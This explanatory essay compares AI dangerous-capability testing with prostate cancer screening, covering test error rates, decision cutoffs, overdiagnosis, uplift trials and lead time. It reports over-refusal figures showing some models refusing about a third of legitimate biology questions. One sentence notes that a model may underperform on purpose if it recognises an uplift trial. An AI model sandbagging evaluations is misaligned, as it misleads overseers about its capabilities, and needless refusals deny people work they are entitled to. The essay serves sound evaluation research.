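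Developers could look for tests with less in common. Jin and colleagues measured what a model knows about dangerous subjects, how well it resists manipulation, and how usable its harmful answers are. The correlations between these measures ranged from 0.33 to 0.56, but this is weak evidence because the study covered only 12 models. By a standard approximation, the true value of even the highest correlation could be anywhere from about zero to 0.86. More importantly, a latent class model assumes that all the tests detect the same condition, and knowing about pathogens is a different condition from being easy to manipulate. Tests similar enough to satisfy this assumption are likely to share errors.

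Dividing the models into two populations does not help either. A developer could treat the models of 2025 as one population and those of 2026 as the other, but this works only if the tests are equally accurate in both years. That is unlikely, since newer models may have been trained on the answers, and a test that was hard in 2025 may be easy a year later.

The method is more promising for checking the AI models that developers often use to mark another model's answers, because there are thousands of answers and people can mark some of them too. The graders' errors are still correlated, though. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports that a model judging the same item repeatedly tends to repeat its mistakes, which makes a simple latent class model biased and overconfident. Allowing for the correlation helped. On one benchmark, intervals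 meant to contain the true value 95% of the time then did so about 90% of the time.

A grader's error rates may also change with what it grades. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that researchers cannot in general apply error rates measured on one AI agent to another. In the study by Jin and colleagues, the AI judge ranked answers in roughly the same order as three human experts but scored them 18 to 24 points higher on a 100-point scale, so the researchers used it only to compare models. Even a perfect grader would show only whether a model had passed the test, not whether it was dangerous.

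### Errors across a battery

A developer has to combine the results of many tests, and the rule for combining them can matter as much as the tests themselves. Suppose a battery has ten tests, each with a specificity of 95% and a sensitivity of 90%, and their errors are independent. If one positive is enough to flag a model, the chance of flagging a harmless model is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. If all ten must be positive, false alarms practically disappear, but the battery misses 1 − 0.90¹⁰, or 65%, of dangerous models.

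| Rule for flagging a model | False alarms, independent errors | Misses, independent errors | False alarms, identical errors | Misses, identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one positive | 40% | almost none | 5% | 10% |
| At least three positives | 1% | almost none | 5% | 10% |
| All ten positive | almost none | 65% | 5% | 10% |

Requiring three positives works extremely well if the tests' errors are independent. But if the tests all make the same mistakes, ten are no better than one, whatever the rule. The errors in real batteries are partly correlated, and nobody can tell how much without a reference standard.

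Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, analyse the first rule mathematically. They arrange tests along a scale of danger and judge a model by the most dangerous thing it has managed to do. A function *r*(*u*) describes how well the tests cover each level *u*. If the threshold is at *y*\* and the model's true level is *y*, the chance of missing that the model has crossed it is

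exp(−∫ *r*(*u*) d*u*), with the integral running from *y*\* to *y*.

For example, if *r* is 2 throughout and the model is one unit past the threshold, the chance of a miss is e⁻², or 14%. If no test covers the range between the threshold and the model's level, the integral is zero and a miss is certain. In one of their simulations, where tests became sparse before the threshold, the chance of a miss was over 80%. A developer should therefore have tests beyond its threshold as well as just below it.

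The formula does not help with false alarms, because Bova and colleagues assume that a model always fails tests above its true level. They also admit that measuring *r* accurately will usually be difficult. The formula may still help developers see which levels their tests cover least.

In practice, developers use judgement instead of a fixed rule. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) recommends overlapping tests, since luck can make a capable model fail a single test or a weak model pass one. Judgement also allows developers to set aside a test they no longer trust. In one test of its ability to run influence campaigns, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its second tier of harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and used simulated people.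 Anthropic may well be right, but Bova and colleagues warn that developers under pressure may dismiss early warnings as false positives and then look for evidence to justify it. A known false-positive rate would make such dismissals easier to check.

### When every strong model tests positive

A test is useful for sorting models only if some pass and some fail. Bayes' rule shows this most simply in terms of odds, the probability that a model is dangerous divided by the probability that it is not. After a positive result,

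new odds = old odds × sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity).

If a battery of tests flags every advanced model, its sensitivity among those models is 100% and its specificity is zero. A flag then multiplies the odds that a model has the dangerous capability by 1, so the developer learns nothing from it. Every advanced model still has to go through the second stage of testing, so the first stage saves no money.

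Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes Anthropic's admission that its most concrete task-based evaluations "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". The company said this made it less confident in its assessment of an unreleased model than in its earlier assessments.

Raising the cut-off partly restores a test's ability to distinguish between models if their scores still differ, but not if all the scores are close to full marks. Developers can still use a saturated test to clear a small or old model that scores poorly on it, but they need harder tests to distinguish between the strongest models.

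### How likely must danger be?

A developer must decide about safeguards even though it does not know its error rates. Let *p* be the probability that a model is dangerous, C_FP the cost of a false alarm (safeguards on a harmless model) and C_FN the cost of a miss (no safeguards on a dangerous one). Adding safeguards has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C_FP, and leaving them off has an expected cost of *p* × C_FN. The developer should add them when the second is larger, which means when

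*p* > C_FP ÷ (C_FP + C_FN).

The cutoff is 10% if a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

Researchers apply the same rule to prostate tests in decision-curve analysis, which the statisticians Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced in 2006. A man who would accept nine needless biopsies to find one significant cancer has a cutoff of 10%. For him, each needless biopsy cancels a ninth of the benefit of finding a cancer. A test's net benefit is the number of cancers it finds minus the weighted number of false alarms. A decision curve shows the net benefit at each cutoff, so patients with different preferences can choose different tests.

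In the earlier illustration of 1,000 men, the first test found 32 cancers with 96 false alarms, and adding a second test left about 29 cancers and 38 false alarms. At a cutoff of 10%, the net benefit is 21 for the first test alone and 25 for both, so the second test is worth having. At 2%, each false alarm counts for one forty-ninth of a cancer, and the first test alone is better, by 30 to 28. The net benefits are equal at a cutoff of about 5%.

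Nobody can draw such a curve for a battery of AI tests, because nobody has the counts of true and false positives. But a developer can choose a cutoff and ask how accurate its tests would need to be.

### A worked case

All the numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose a new model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and the battery has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%. After a positive result the probability is

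0.10 × 0.90 ÷ (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.30) = 25%.

After a negative result, the chance of danger is 0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.63), or 1.6%. A positive result would mean a 3% chance of danger if the chance before testing were 1%, and a 56% chance if it were 30%.

A flagged model takes a second test, which has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% among flagged models. A second positive result raises the probability that the model has the dangerous capability from 25% to 73%. A negative result lowers it to 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.675), or 6.9%.

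| Cost of a miss, relative to a false alarm | Cutoff | Battery negative (1.6%) | Battery positive, second test negative (6.9%) | Both positive (73%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 16.7% | No safeguards | No safeguards | Safeguards |
| 30 times | 3.2% | No safeguards | Safeguards | Safeguards |
| 100 times | 1.0% | Safeguards | Safeguards | Safeguards |

If a miss is five times as bad as a false alarm, the second test is useful. A flagged model has a 25% chance of being dangerous, which is high enough to require safeguards, and a negative second test removes that need. A negative result is enough to do this as long as a miss is less than 13.5 times as bad as a false alarm.

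If a miss is 30 times as bad as a false alarm, a negative result on the second test is no longer enough to clear a flagged model. If it is 100 times as bad, the probability stays above the cutoff even when the battery's result is negative, so the developer should add safeguards whatever the results. The second test could then clear a flagged model only if its sensitivity were above 97%, assuming its specificity stayed at 90%. A second stage designed to reduce false alarms, as MRI does for PSA, therefore suits cases where a miss is only modestly worse than a false alarm.

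When a miss is much more harmful, it may be better to give the second test to models that the battery has cleared. If the second test is as accurate as before, passing it lowers a cleared model's probability of being dangerous from 1.6% to about 0.35%, which is below the 1% cutoff. The developer could leave safeguards off about 57% of new models, compared with none under the original sequence. To reach the cutoff, the second test would need to catch only 43% of the dangerous models that the battery missed. But another set of similar questions is unlikely to be enough, because the second test has to detect dangers that the battery did not.

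### Would the alarm ever stop?

Critics could reply that SecureBio's argument about the harm of a miss implies that testing could be a waste of money. If a miss is a million times as bad as a false alarm, the cutoff for the probability of danger is one in a million. In the worked case, a model could get below that by passing eight tests as good as the second one, provided their errors were independent. But suppose there is one chance in 1,000 that a dangerous model would pass every test for a single reason, such as poor elicitation. The probability of danger could then never fall below about one in 10,000, however many tests the model passed, so every model would need safeguards forever.

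C_FN is the harm that safeguards would be expected to prevent if the model were dangerous, which is less than the full cost of a catastrophe. Suppose an attack would do $200 billion of damage, there is a 1 in 50 chance that someone would use the model to carry it out, and safeguards would stop half of such attempts. A miss then costs $2 billion on average. If needless safeguards cost $20 million, the ratio of the two costs is 100. If the chance of an attack is instead 1 in 1,000, the ratio is 5. These figures are invented, but they show that the ratio depends heavily on how likely misuse is, which is about as uncertain as the error rates.

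Developers can also respond in more than one way, and each response has its own cutoff. In the worked case, a model with a 6.9% chance of being dangerous needs safeguards if a miss is 100 times as bad as adding them. If delaying the release would be 50 times as bad as adding safeguards and would prevent the same harm, the ratio for a delay is only 2 and the cutoff is 33%. Since 6.9% is below that cutoff, the developer should add the safeguards and release the model without delay.

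Less burdensome safeguards also make an alarm that lasts a long time easier to accept. Claude Fable 5's deliberately cautious safeguards affected fewer than 5% of sessions on average when it launched in June 2026, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic later sharply cut the number of blocked biology requests. Reducing the burden lowers the cutoff further, so more models need safeguards, but each false alarm does less damage.

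False alarms do harm, however. Gekker and colleagues point out that an overly strict evaluation can deprive people of a model's benefits and make them lose trust in the evaluation, so that they ignore it when the danger is real. C_FP should include that loss, which probably grows with every false alarm.

These replies justify keeping inexpensive safeguards on the most advanced models without proof that they are dangerous. They do not settle whether to stop development. Someone who thinks a miss would be a million times worse than stopping will want to stop whatever the tests find, while someone who puts the ratio at 2 will first want strong evidence, which better tests might provide.

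## Can a dangerous capability be overdiagnosed?

A test can do harm even when its result is correct. Suppose a 70-year-old man has a raised PSA and a biopsy correctly finds cancer. If he would have died of a heart attack at 78, before the cancer caused any symptoms, finding the cancer did him no good. This is overdiagnosis, and it differs from a false alarm because the cancer is real.

*Estimating lead time and overdiagnosis in cancer screening programmes*, a paper on statistical methods, defines overdiagnosis by comparing two times. Let *L* be the time from detection by screening to when symptoms would have led to a diagnosis, and *T* the time from detection to death. A man is overdiagnosed if *L* > *T*. Whether a cancer is overdiagnosed therefore depends on the man as well as the tumour, so a cancer that is overdiagnosed at 80 might have been worth finding at 50.

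Doctors could find many such cancers. The UK National Screening Committee's *Screening for prostate cancer* (2026), a reply to critics of the committee's advice, estimates that 29% of men in their sixties and almost half of men over 80 have an undetected prostate cancer. A man whose cancer is found by screening can never know whether he was overdiagnosed, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the test. Researchers can only estimate what share of a group was overdiagnosed.

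### Counting the excess cases

In an ideal study, doctors would test men, hide the results from them and count those who died without ever being diagnosed. That would be unethical, as Brentnall, Rebolj and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of Age on Prostate Cancer Overdiagnosis*, point out, so they used the CAP trial instead. The men invited to screening start with more diagnoses, because the test finds cancers early. Once screening stops, the uninvited men begin to catch up as their own cancers cause symptoms. Any excess that remains when they have finished catching up consists of cancers that would never have come to light. As a share of the cancers that screening found, it is

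(*P*₁ − *P*₀) ÷ *R*,

where *P*₁ and *P*₀ are the shares of invited and uninvited men with a diagnosis, and *R* is the share of invited men whose cancer the screening test found. After 15 years this was (7.08% − 6.94%) ÷ 1.19%, or about 12%, with a confidence interval from 0% to 27%. The excess had been about 80% after five years and 40% after ten. A trial with short follow-up therefore exaggerates overdiagnosis, because it counts diagnoses that were merely early as unnecessary.

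The 12% does not account for deaths from other causes, which stop some men from catching up. Brentnall and colleagues added English death rates to estimate overdiagnosis at each age. The last column shows the predictions of the UK committee's model for a single test.

| Age at screening | Chance of dying within 15 years | Overdiagnosed, estimated from CAP | Overdiagnosed, UK model |
|---|---|---|---|
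| 50 | 10% | 16% | 28% |
| 59 (60 in the UK model) | 20% | 20% | 50% |
| 64 | 30% | 24% | – |
| 70 | 49% | 32% | 82% |
| 80 | 89% | 58% | – |

The UK model uses the other main method, simulation. It follows imaginary men from the age of 20, some of whom develop cancer, and compares their lives with and without screening. A simulation can include repeated tests and MRI scans, which CAP did not have. But it needs assumptions about how untreated cancers grow, and researchers cannot check many of these.

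Brentnall and colleagues think the model's figures are substantial overestimates, especially as CAP had no MRI stage to filter out harmless cancers. The committee replies that the model's rates are similar to an American model's at younger ages, but concedes that they are higher than other models' at older ages. According to a critique commissioned by the charity Prostate Cancer Research (2026), the model's definition of overdiagnosis is unclear.

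The CAP estimate seems the better guide to a single test in men under 65, because it is based on observed diagnoses. It is probably too low for repeated screening, which finds cancers at an earlier stage. PSA testing among the uninvited men may also have hidden some of the excess, and in an extreme case the 12% would rise to 20%. By both methods' estimates, overdiagnosis rises steeply with age.

### Three figures that seem to disagree

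Roobol and colleagues found that men invited to screening in ERSPC were diagnosed at a 30% higher rate than the control group, counting all cancers, including those found through symptoms. The other two figures are shares of the cancers that screening found. Screening found cancer in about 70 of every 1,000 men invited, so the 27 extra diagnoses per 1,000 equal roughly 39% of those cancers. Some of the 27 would have been diagnosed later without screening, since half of the men had been followed for eight years or less after their last test.

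The UK model predicts that half of screen-detected cancers at age 60 are overdiagnosed. This prediction covers the rest of a man's life, so if the model is right, it is the estimate closest to the definition of overdiagnosis.

The third figure is the UK National Screening Committee's estimate that about 80% of men whose cancer is found by screening have one that is not life-threatening and could be left alone. A footnote describes it as an "expert-derived summary statistic" based on three studies. It may come from the same data as the committee's infographic, in which 5 of 28 diagnosed men have a high-risk or advanced cancer and the other 23, or 82%, do not. The infographic counts only 20 of the 28, or 71%, as overdiagnosed. A cancer that is not life-threatening is not necessarily overdiagnosed, because it can still cause symptoms and be diagnosed later.

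A cancer's grade cannot settle whether it was overdiagnosed either. Prostate Cancer UK's *Evidence review of prostate cancer overdiagnosis in the MRI era* (2025) calls it misleading to treat every clinically insignificant cancer as overdiagnosed, because a few of them progress. Even a high-grade cancer may be overdiagnosed in a man of 85, who may die of something else before it causes symptoms.

### Watching instead of treating

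Doctors cannot tell which cancers are overdiagnosed, but they can avoid treating every one immediately. Active surveillance separates the diagnosis from the decision to treat.

*Fifteen-Year Outcomes after Monitoring, Surgery, or Radiotherapy for Prostate Cancer* (Hamdy, Donovan and colleagues, 2023) reports the best evidence on this, which comes from the ProtecT trial. The researchers randomly assigned 1,643 men, whose cancers had been found by PSA testing and had not spread, to monitoring, surgery or radiotherapy. The monitored men had a PSA test every three months in the first year and every six to twelve months after that. A 50% rise in PSA within a year, or any concern from the man or his doctor, led to a review.

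| After a median of 15 years | Monitoring | Surgery | Radiotherapy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Died of prostate cancer | 3.1% | 2.2% | 2.9% |
| Died of any cause | 23% | 21% | 21% |
| Cancer had spread | 9.4% | 4.7% | 5.0% |
| Started long-term hormone therapy | 12.7% | 7.2% | 7.7% |
| Had surgery or radiotherapy | 61% | 90% | 92% |

The differences in deaths were small enough to be due to chance, but with only 45 prostate cancer deaths in total, the trial could not rule out that surgery prevents some. The cancer also spread in about twice as many men with monitoring as with surgery.

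Monitoring often only postponed treatment. By the end, 61% of the monitored men had received surgery or radiotherapy, and 24% were alive without any treatment for their cancer. The committee notes that some men switched to treatment for reasons other than the progression of their cancer, including personal choice, a doctor's advice and anxiety.

Surveillance has since become normal for low-risk cancer in Britain. Prostate Cancer Research reports that the share of men with low-risk cancer who have surgery or radiotherapy fell from 16% in 2018–19 to 7% in the latest audit. In the United States, up to 40% of men with a grade group 1 cancer are still treated, according to UCLA Health's *Should lowest-risk prostate ‘cancer’ still be called cancer?*.

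Some specialists think the word "cancer" frightens these men into treatment, and want to call grade group 1 a precancerous condition instead. UCLA Health describes a model in which the new name would prevent about 2,835 US deaths a year because more men would agree to screening, but would cause about 452 among men who abandoned surveillance. Both numbers depend on guesses about how people would react. AUA News' *Reclassifying Gleason 6 Cancer Is a Flawed Solution for Overtreatment* objects that many low-risk men already miss their follow-up, and that some insurers might stop paying for follow-up. NEJM Clinician reported in 2025 that fifty experts had met to discuss the change and reached no final conclusion.

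In the ProtecT trial, 53 of the 104 men whose cancer spread had been in grade group 1 at diagnosis. Their biopsies had probably missed a more dangerous part of the tumour in some cases, since about a third of the men who had surgery within a year turned out to have a higher grade than their biopsy had shown. A biopsy that finds only grade group 1 cancer, which may be harmless, therefore doesn't prove that a man has nothing worse.

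### The counterpart in an AI model

By analogy, a dangerous capability is overdiagnosed if the model has it but it would cause no additional harm even without safeguards. This could be because attackers can get the same help elsewhere, because they still lack something the model can't provide, such as a laboratory, or because nobody with access to the model tries to misuse it.

OpenAI builds the first of these into its definitions. Its *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists "net new" risk among the requirements for tracking a capability. To reach the High threshold in biology, a model must give novices help they would not otherwise have. If they could get the same help from a textbook, the model is below the threshold, and flagging it is a false positive, not overdiagnosis.

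Counting only new risk can miss a gradual increase, however. If each developer compares its model with the best one already available, each release may add too little to matter on its own while the total help available to an attacker keeps growing.

### What evidence would show it?

An uplift trial is the most direct way to find out whether a model improves people's performance. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends at least three conditions: people working with web search and other ordinary tools, the model working alone, and people working with the model. The uplift ratio is the performance of people with the model divided by that of people without it. A ratio of 1 means the model makes no difference to performance. If people without the model always fail and some people with it succeed, the ratio is infinite, which the researchers treat as a warning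 that the model has given people a new ability.

A comparison with web search measures what AI adds, but not what one particular model adds. To measure that, the control group should have the best existing open-weight model, meaning one whose weights anyone can download. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI researchers made this kind of comparison using automated tests instead of people. They trained their open-weight model, gpt-oss, to be as capable as possible in biology, and compared it with the Chinese open-weight models DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3. They did not give the Chinese models the same extra training, so the comparison may exaggerate how much gpt-oss adds.

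A trial that finds no significant difference does not show that a model adds no harm, because a small trial may miss a real difference. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out any effect large enough to matter. They give a fivefold uplift as an example. The Active Site trial of novices comes close to passing that test, since its plausible range for success on a typical task stopped at 2.6 times. But it does not rule out a doubling, which an official worried about pandemics might consider too much.

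*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes something closer to overdiagnosis. The model it studied passed the threshold for expert-level instruction in every area tested, yet biology showed the least uplift, and the researchers detected no scientific uplift in chemistry. The model still came close to the threshold for improving the practical side of existing chemistry plans, so a developer could not dismiss the danger there.

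A finding of no uplift may also be wrong. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) calls the evidence on biology ambiguous and uneven, and warns that a model may underperform if it recognises that it is in an uplift trial.

None of this shows how common overdiagnosis is among AI models. Counting excess cases, as in CAP, would require one group of models whose developers looked for dangerous capabilities and another whose developers did not. Researchers would then wait to see how many of the second group's capabilities were revealed through misuse. There are too few models for such a comparison, and serious misuse is too rare. The groups would also contaminate each other, as in PLCO, because an attacker who could not get help from a model in one group could turn to the other. And if no attack occurred, researchers could not tell whether safeguards had prevented one or nobody had planned one.

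Safeguards can be justified even if overdiagnosis is common. Suppose 99 of every 100 models with a dangerous capability would never cause harm, even without safeguards. To minimize expected harm, a developer should still safeguard all 100 if leaving a harmful model unprotected is more than 99 times as bad as safeguarding a harmless one. A man can reasonably refuse prostate surgery at such odds because the worst outcome is his own death, whereas a dangerous model could harm many other people.

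### What unneeded safeguards cost

The best-measured harm is the refusal of legitimate questions. In *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift*, Mahato (2026) put legitimate biology questions to several models. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 33% of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 32%, while Google's Gemini 3.5 and OpenAI's o4-mini refused none. The questions came from a collection built to provoke unnecessary refusals, so a working biologist would probably meet fewer. The refusals were also selective. In another test, Claude Opus refused questions with possible harmful uses 55 percentage points more often than harmless questions on the same topics.

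These refusals are a drawback of safeguards whether or not the danger is real. They have no offsetting benefit only if the capability is overdiagnosed, and Mahato did not measure whether they prevented any harm. Anthropic's later decision to block far fewer biology requests on Fable 5 suggests that at least some of the refusals were avoidable.

Delays are harder to assess. The tests that confirmed Astra's Critical rating ruled out a false positive, but not overdiagnosis, because nobody knows whether an attacker would have used the model to do serious damage. While OpenAI delayed the release, people who wanted to use Astra to find and fix flaws in their own software had to wait.

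Deciding not to publish a model's weights has a different downside. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists what users lose. Hospitals and other organisations with sensitive data can run an open-weight model on their own computers, and security teams can adapt one to their own systems. Some safety research also needs direct access to the weights. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, which has an obvious interest in these benefits.

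### Surveillance and vetted access

Monitored access is the nearest AI equivalent of active surveillance. The developer accepts that the model is capable of harm, releases it anyway, and watches for misuse instead of blocking every risky request. If a problem appears, the developer can tighten the safeguards.

Unlike doctors, who monitor the tumour, developers have to monitor their users. Prostate cancer usually grows slowly enough for a test every few months, but someone could get what he needs from a model in an afternoon, so monitoring has to work in real time where the possible harm is severe. Developers also need to decide in advance when to act, using something like ProtecT's rule about a 50% rise in PSA. Without such a rule, they may tighten safeguards out of anxiety, as some of the monitored men chose surgery, or delay tightening them because customers would complain.

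Vetted access reduces the danger by limiting who can use the model. As an illustration, suppose each user has a one in 100 million chance of carrying out a serious attack with the model's help. If *N* people use it independently, the chance of at least one attack is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁸)ᴺ.

If each user independently has a 1 in 100 million chance of trying to misuse a model, the chance that at least one will try is 63% with 100 million users and 0.01% with 10,000 approved users, even if vetting doesn't make the average user more trustworthy. The argument that nobody will try is therefore weak for a model open to everyone and much stronger for one limited to known laboratories. Anthropic's restriction of Mythos to approved organisations follows this logic, but a capable researcher without a recognised employer may find it hard to get approval.

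### When nobody can change their mind

The case for leaving an overdiagnosed cancer alone does not apply directly to AI models. An untreated cancer harms one man, who can weigh the risk for himself, while a released model can help anyone who obtains it to harm people who had no say in its release.

The difference is greatest for open weights. A developer can publish a closed model's weights later, but it cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. Tse and colleagues add that the developer can no longer see how people use the model, and that users can remove its safeguards with further training. One person who does so can pass the altered copy to everyone else. They conclude that developers of open-weight models should set more cautious triggers before release. Notably, a company that publishes its own weights accepts this conclusion.

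They also see reason for less alarm, because running and retraining the largest open-weight models takes a lot of computing power and expertise. They therefore expect the danger from the most advanced ones to come mainly from well-resourced attackers, though that may change if computing becomes cheaper.

A judgement that a capability is overdiagnosed can also go out of date. An obstacle that stops attackers today may disappear when someone sells a better laboratory kit, or an attacker may take an interest in a model that nobody previously wanted to misuse. Unlike the developer of an open-weight model, the developer of a closed model can respond by restoring the safeguards, much as a doctor can operate on a man whose PSA has started to rise.

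The case for publishing a model's weights is strongest when an equally capable model is already free to download, because withholding another would protect few people. But this argument cannot justify the first such release, and if that release was a mistake, every later developer who uses the comparison is basing their decision on that mistake.

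## Does earlier detection buy time to act?

Suppose a man will die of prostate cancer at 75 whatever his doctors do. If they diagnose it at 70, when it starts to cause symptoms, he lives for 5 years after the diagnosis. If a PSA test leads them to diagnose it at 63, he lives for 12. His survival after diagnosis has more than doubled, but he still dies at 75 and spends seven more years knowing that he has cancer.

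Those seven years are the lead time, which is how much earlier the test detects the cancer. Lead-time bias is the mistake of counting them as extra life. An early warning about an AI model can likewise bring no benefit if nobody uses the extra time.

### Why the trials count deaths

Because of this bias, earlier diagnosis can raise five-year survival rates even when no one lives longer. The National Cancer Institute's *Crunching Numbers* gives the example of men who die of lung cancer at 70. If doctors diagnose them at 67, their five-year survival rate is 0%. If screening finds the same cancers at 60, the rate is 100%, even though the men still die at 70.

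Overdiagnosis inflates survival rates too. Suppose 400 of 1,000 cancer patients are alive after five years, a survival rate of 40%. Screening also finds 2,000 people with harmless cancers, who all survive. The survival rate is now 80% (2,400 of 3,000), although the same 600 people have died.

The PSA trials avoid both errors by comparing deaths among all the men invited with deaths among all the men not invited, counting from the day they joined the trial. An earlier or extra diagnosis cannot affect that comparison unless it changes who dies. Yet in a survey of 412 doctors reported by the National Cancer Institute, 76% wrongly thought better five-year survival showed that a test saves lives, almost as many as the 81% who correctly thought a lower death rate showed it.

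Earlier detection helps only if earlier treatment works better. The National Cancer Institute's *Cancer Screening Overview (PDQ®)* gives the example of neuroblastoma, a childhood cancer. A Japanese screening programme found it in ten times as many infants as doctors found in unscreened populations, but did not reduce deaths from the disease. PSA screening does better. In ERSPC, it prevented about two prostate cancer deaths per 1,000 men invited, and earlier detection gave those men extra years of life.

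### How early PSA testing finds cancer

Nobody can observe one man's lead time, because nobody knows when his symptoms would have appeared. Researchers can estimate an average from the sojourn time, the period in which a test could find a cancer that has not yet caused symptoms. *A note on the catch-up time method* gives the usual formula:

share of men with a hidden cancer = new cases per year without screening × mean sojourn time.

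In the Rotterdam part of ERSPC, the first tests found cancer in about 54 of every 1,000 men, while about 3.2 per 1,000 men in the control group were diagnosed each year. The first tests therefore found about 17 years' worth of cases. This overestimates the sojourn time, the period when a test can detect a cancer before it causes symptoms, because some of those cancers would never have caused symptoms and new cases become more common as men age. *Mean sojourn time, overdiagnosis, and reduction in advanced stage prostate cancer* accounts for age and estimates 11.3 to 12.6 years for men aged 50 to 69. The lead time is shorter, since a test usually finds a cancer partway through that period.

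*Lead Times and Overdetection Due to Prostate-Specific Antigen Screening* (Draisma, Boer and colleagues, 2003) simulated screening with a computer model fitted to the Rotterdam results. *Lead time and overdiagnosis in prostate-specific antigen screening* (Draisma, Etzioni and colleagues, 2009) compared three models of screening in American men.

| Screening | Mean lead time |
|---|---|
| One test at 55 (2003) | 12.3 years |
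| One test at 75 (2003) | 6.0 years |
| A test every four years from 55 to 67 (2003) | 11.2 years |
| American testing at ages 54 to 80 (2009) | 5.4 to 6.9 years |

The figure for 75-year-olds is lower partly because the 2003 study ends the lead time when a man dies of something else. The American figures include only cancers that doctors would eventually have diagnosed without screening. Averages in earlier studies ranged from 3 to 12 years, and Draisma and colleagues conclude that the definition of lead time and the population studied can make a large difference.

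The CAP trial provides a check that depends less on simulation. Brentnall and colleagues estimate from it that at most half of the cancers found at a first test would have caused symptoms within eight years. They cannot yet tell whether some lead times exceed 15 years. By all these estimates, doctors have years to act. The time can be much shorter for other cancers: *Estimating lead time and overdiagnosis in cancer screening programmes* puts the average in Slovenian breast screening at 1.8 years for tumours that would have progressed.

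### Slow tumours and fast ones

Periodic tests are better at finding slow tumours than fast ones. Suppose men have a perfectly accurate test every four years. Screening will always find a tumour that takes eight years to cause symptoms, but it has only a one in four chance of finding one that takes a year. If the two kinds are equally common, all the cancers that screening misses are fast, and four in five of those it finds are slow.

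This is length bias, named after the length of the hidden period. *The screening mammography paradox* compares it to reaching into a newly opened bag of potato chips, where you are more likely to pull out a big one. Patients whose cancers are found by screening will therefore tend to outlive other patients even if early treatment doesn't help them. Overdiagnosis is the extreme case, in which the patient dies before the hidden period ends.

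*A model of the natural history of screen-detected prostate cancer* estimates ranges of lead times across men of different ages for a PSA test every two years.

| Grade group | Average lead time |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9.9–14.1 years |
| 2 or 3 | 8.0–9.3 years |
| 4 or 5 | 5.0–6.0 years |

Even the most aggressive cancers have an average lead time longer than the four years between tests at most ERSPC centres. This helps explain why so few cancers appeared between tests in Rotterdam. By July 2000, screening there had found 1,218 cancers, and only 23 others had been diagnosed outside the programme among men in the screening group. Draisma and colleagues concluded that, with lead times this long, doctors could test men less often than once a year.

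### What a warning is worth

An AI test can flag a capability months before anyone could use it to do harm. The value of the warning depends on its margin:

margin = time until harm becomes possible − time needed to put safeguards in place.

In this illustration, safeguards take four months to build.

| Case | Months from warning to possible harm | Months before work starts | Months to build safeguards | Margin in months |
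|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer acts at once | 7 | 0 | 4 | +3 |
| The developer first disputes the result | 7 | 4 | 4 | −1 |
| The capability grows faster than expected | 3 | 0 | 4 | −1 |
| There is no warning | 0 | 0 | 4 | −4 |

A negative margin is how long someone could misuse the model before the safeguards are ready. A late warning can still be useful, since one month without safeguards is better than four. But if the developer would have started work on the same day without the warning, then the warning, like the diagnosis at 63, only makes detection earlier without changing the outcome.

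Unlike a doctor, a developer can also postpone the harm by not releasing the model. In the second and third cases, a delay of one month would be enough. Delaying release works only if nobody steals the model and no competitor releases an equally dangerous one.

### How late might the tests be?

Bova and colleagues also use their model to study how late a developer might discover that it has crossed a threshold. The model already includes the scale of danger, the sensitivity of the tests and the threshold, and they add the speed at which danger rises. In the main examples, the scale runs from 0 to 10, the threshold is at 5, and danger rises by one unit per time step.

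If the developer's estimate *ŷ* is the highest level at which the AI system has passed a test, and *y* is the true level, the bias is the average error:

bias = E[*ŷ* | *y*] − *y*.

The model excludes false positives, so the estimate can be too low but never too high. (The paper calls this bias positive, but by this formula an underestimate is negative.) If the tests have the same sensitivity *k* at every level, the estimate eventually settles about 1/*k* below the true level. With a *k* of 0.5, a system at level 8 would seem to be at about level 6.

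The lag is the time between crossing the threshold and the first test result that reveals it. The simulations compare strong tests with tests a quarter as sensitive, and then make both kinds much less sensitive above level 6.

| Tests | Chance of never detecting the crossing | Average lag if detected |
|---|---|---|
| Strong at every level | almost none | 0.5 steps |
| Weak at every level | just under 10% | 1.5 steps |
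| Strong up to level 6, very weak above it | about 10% | just under 0.5 steps |
| Weak up to level 6, very weak above it | 40% | 1.27 steps |

The average lag is shorter in the last row than in the second, although the tests are worse. The average includes only detected crossings, and the worse tests miss many that the better ones would have detected late. A developer that published only its average lag would seem to have improved. Judging screening by survival after diagnosis is a similar mistake, because that figure also leaves out part of what matters.

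Putting most of the tests above level 6 adds about one step to the lag and leads the developer to badly underestimate the danger on the way to the threshold. Bova and colleagues therefore recommend dividing the budget between tests near the current level and harder ones. They also simulate a race between companies in which spending on new tests falls. Estimates of the danger stay accurate for a while because of the early investment, then quickly become much too low.

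All the numbers are illustrative, and the researchers did not apply the model to a real set of tests. They acknowledge that real dangers may not fit on a single scale. The model measures time in steps of AI progress, not months, and leaves out the time needed to build safeguards. It shows how gaps in testing cause delays, but it cannot predict how late a particular company would be.

### Safety buffers

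Since tests may reveal a crossing only after it has happened, developers set the alarm below the level they are worried about. The gap is called a safety buffer. It has to cover the wait for the next test as well as the time needed to prepare safeguards:

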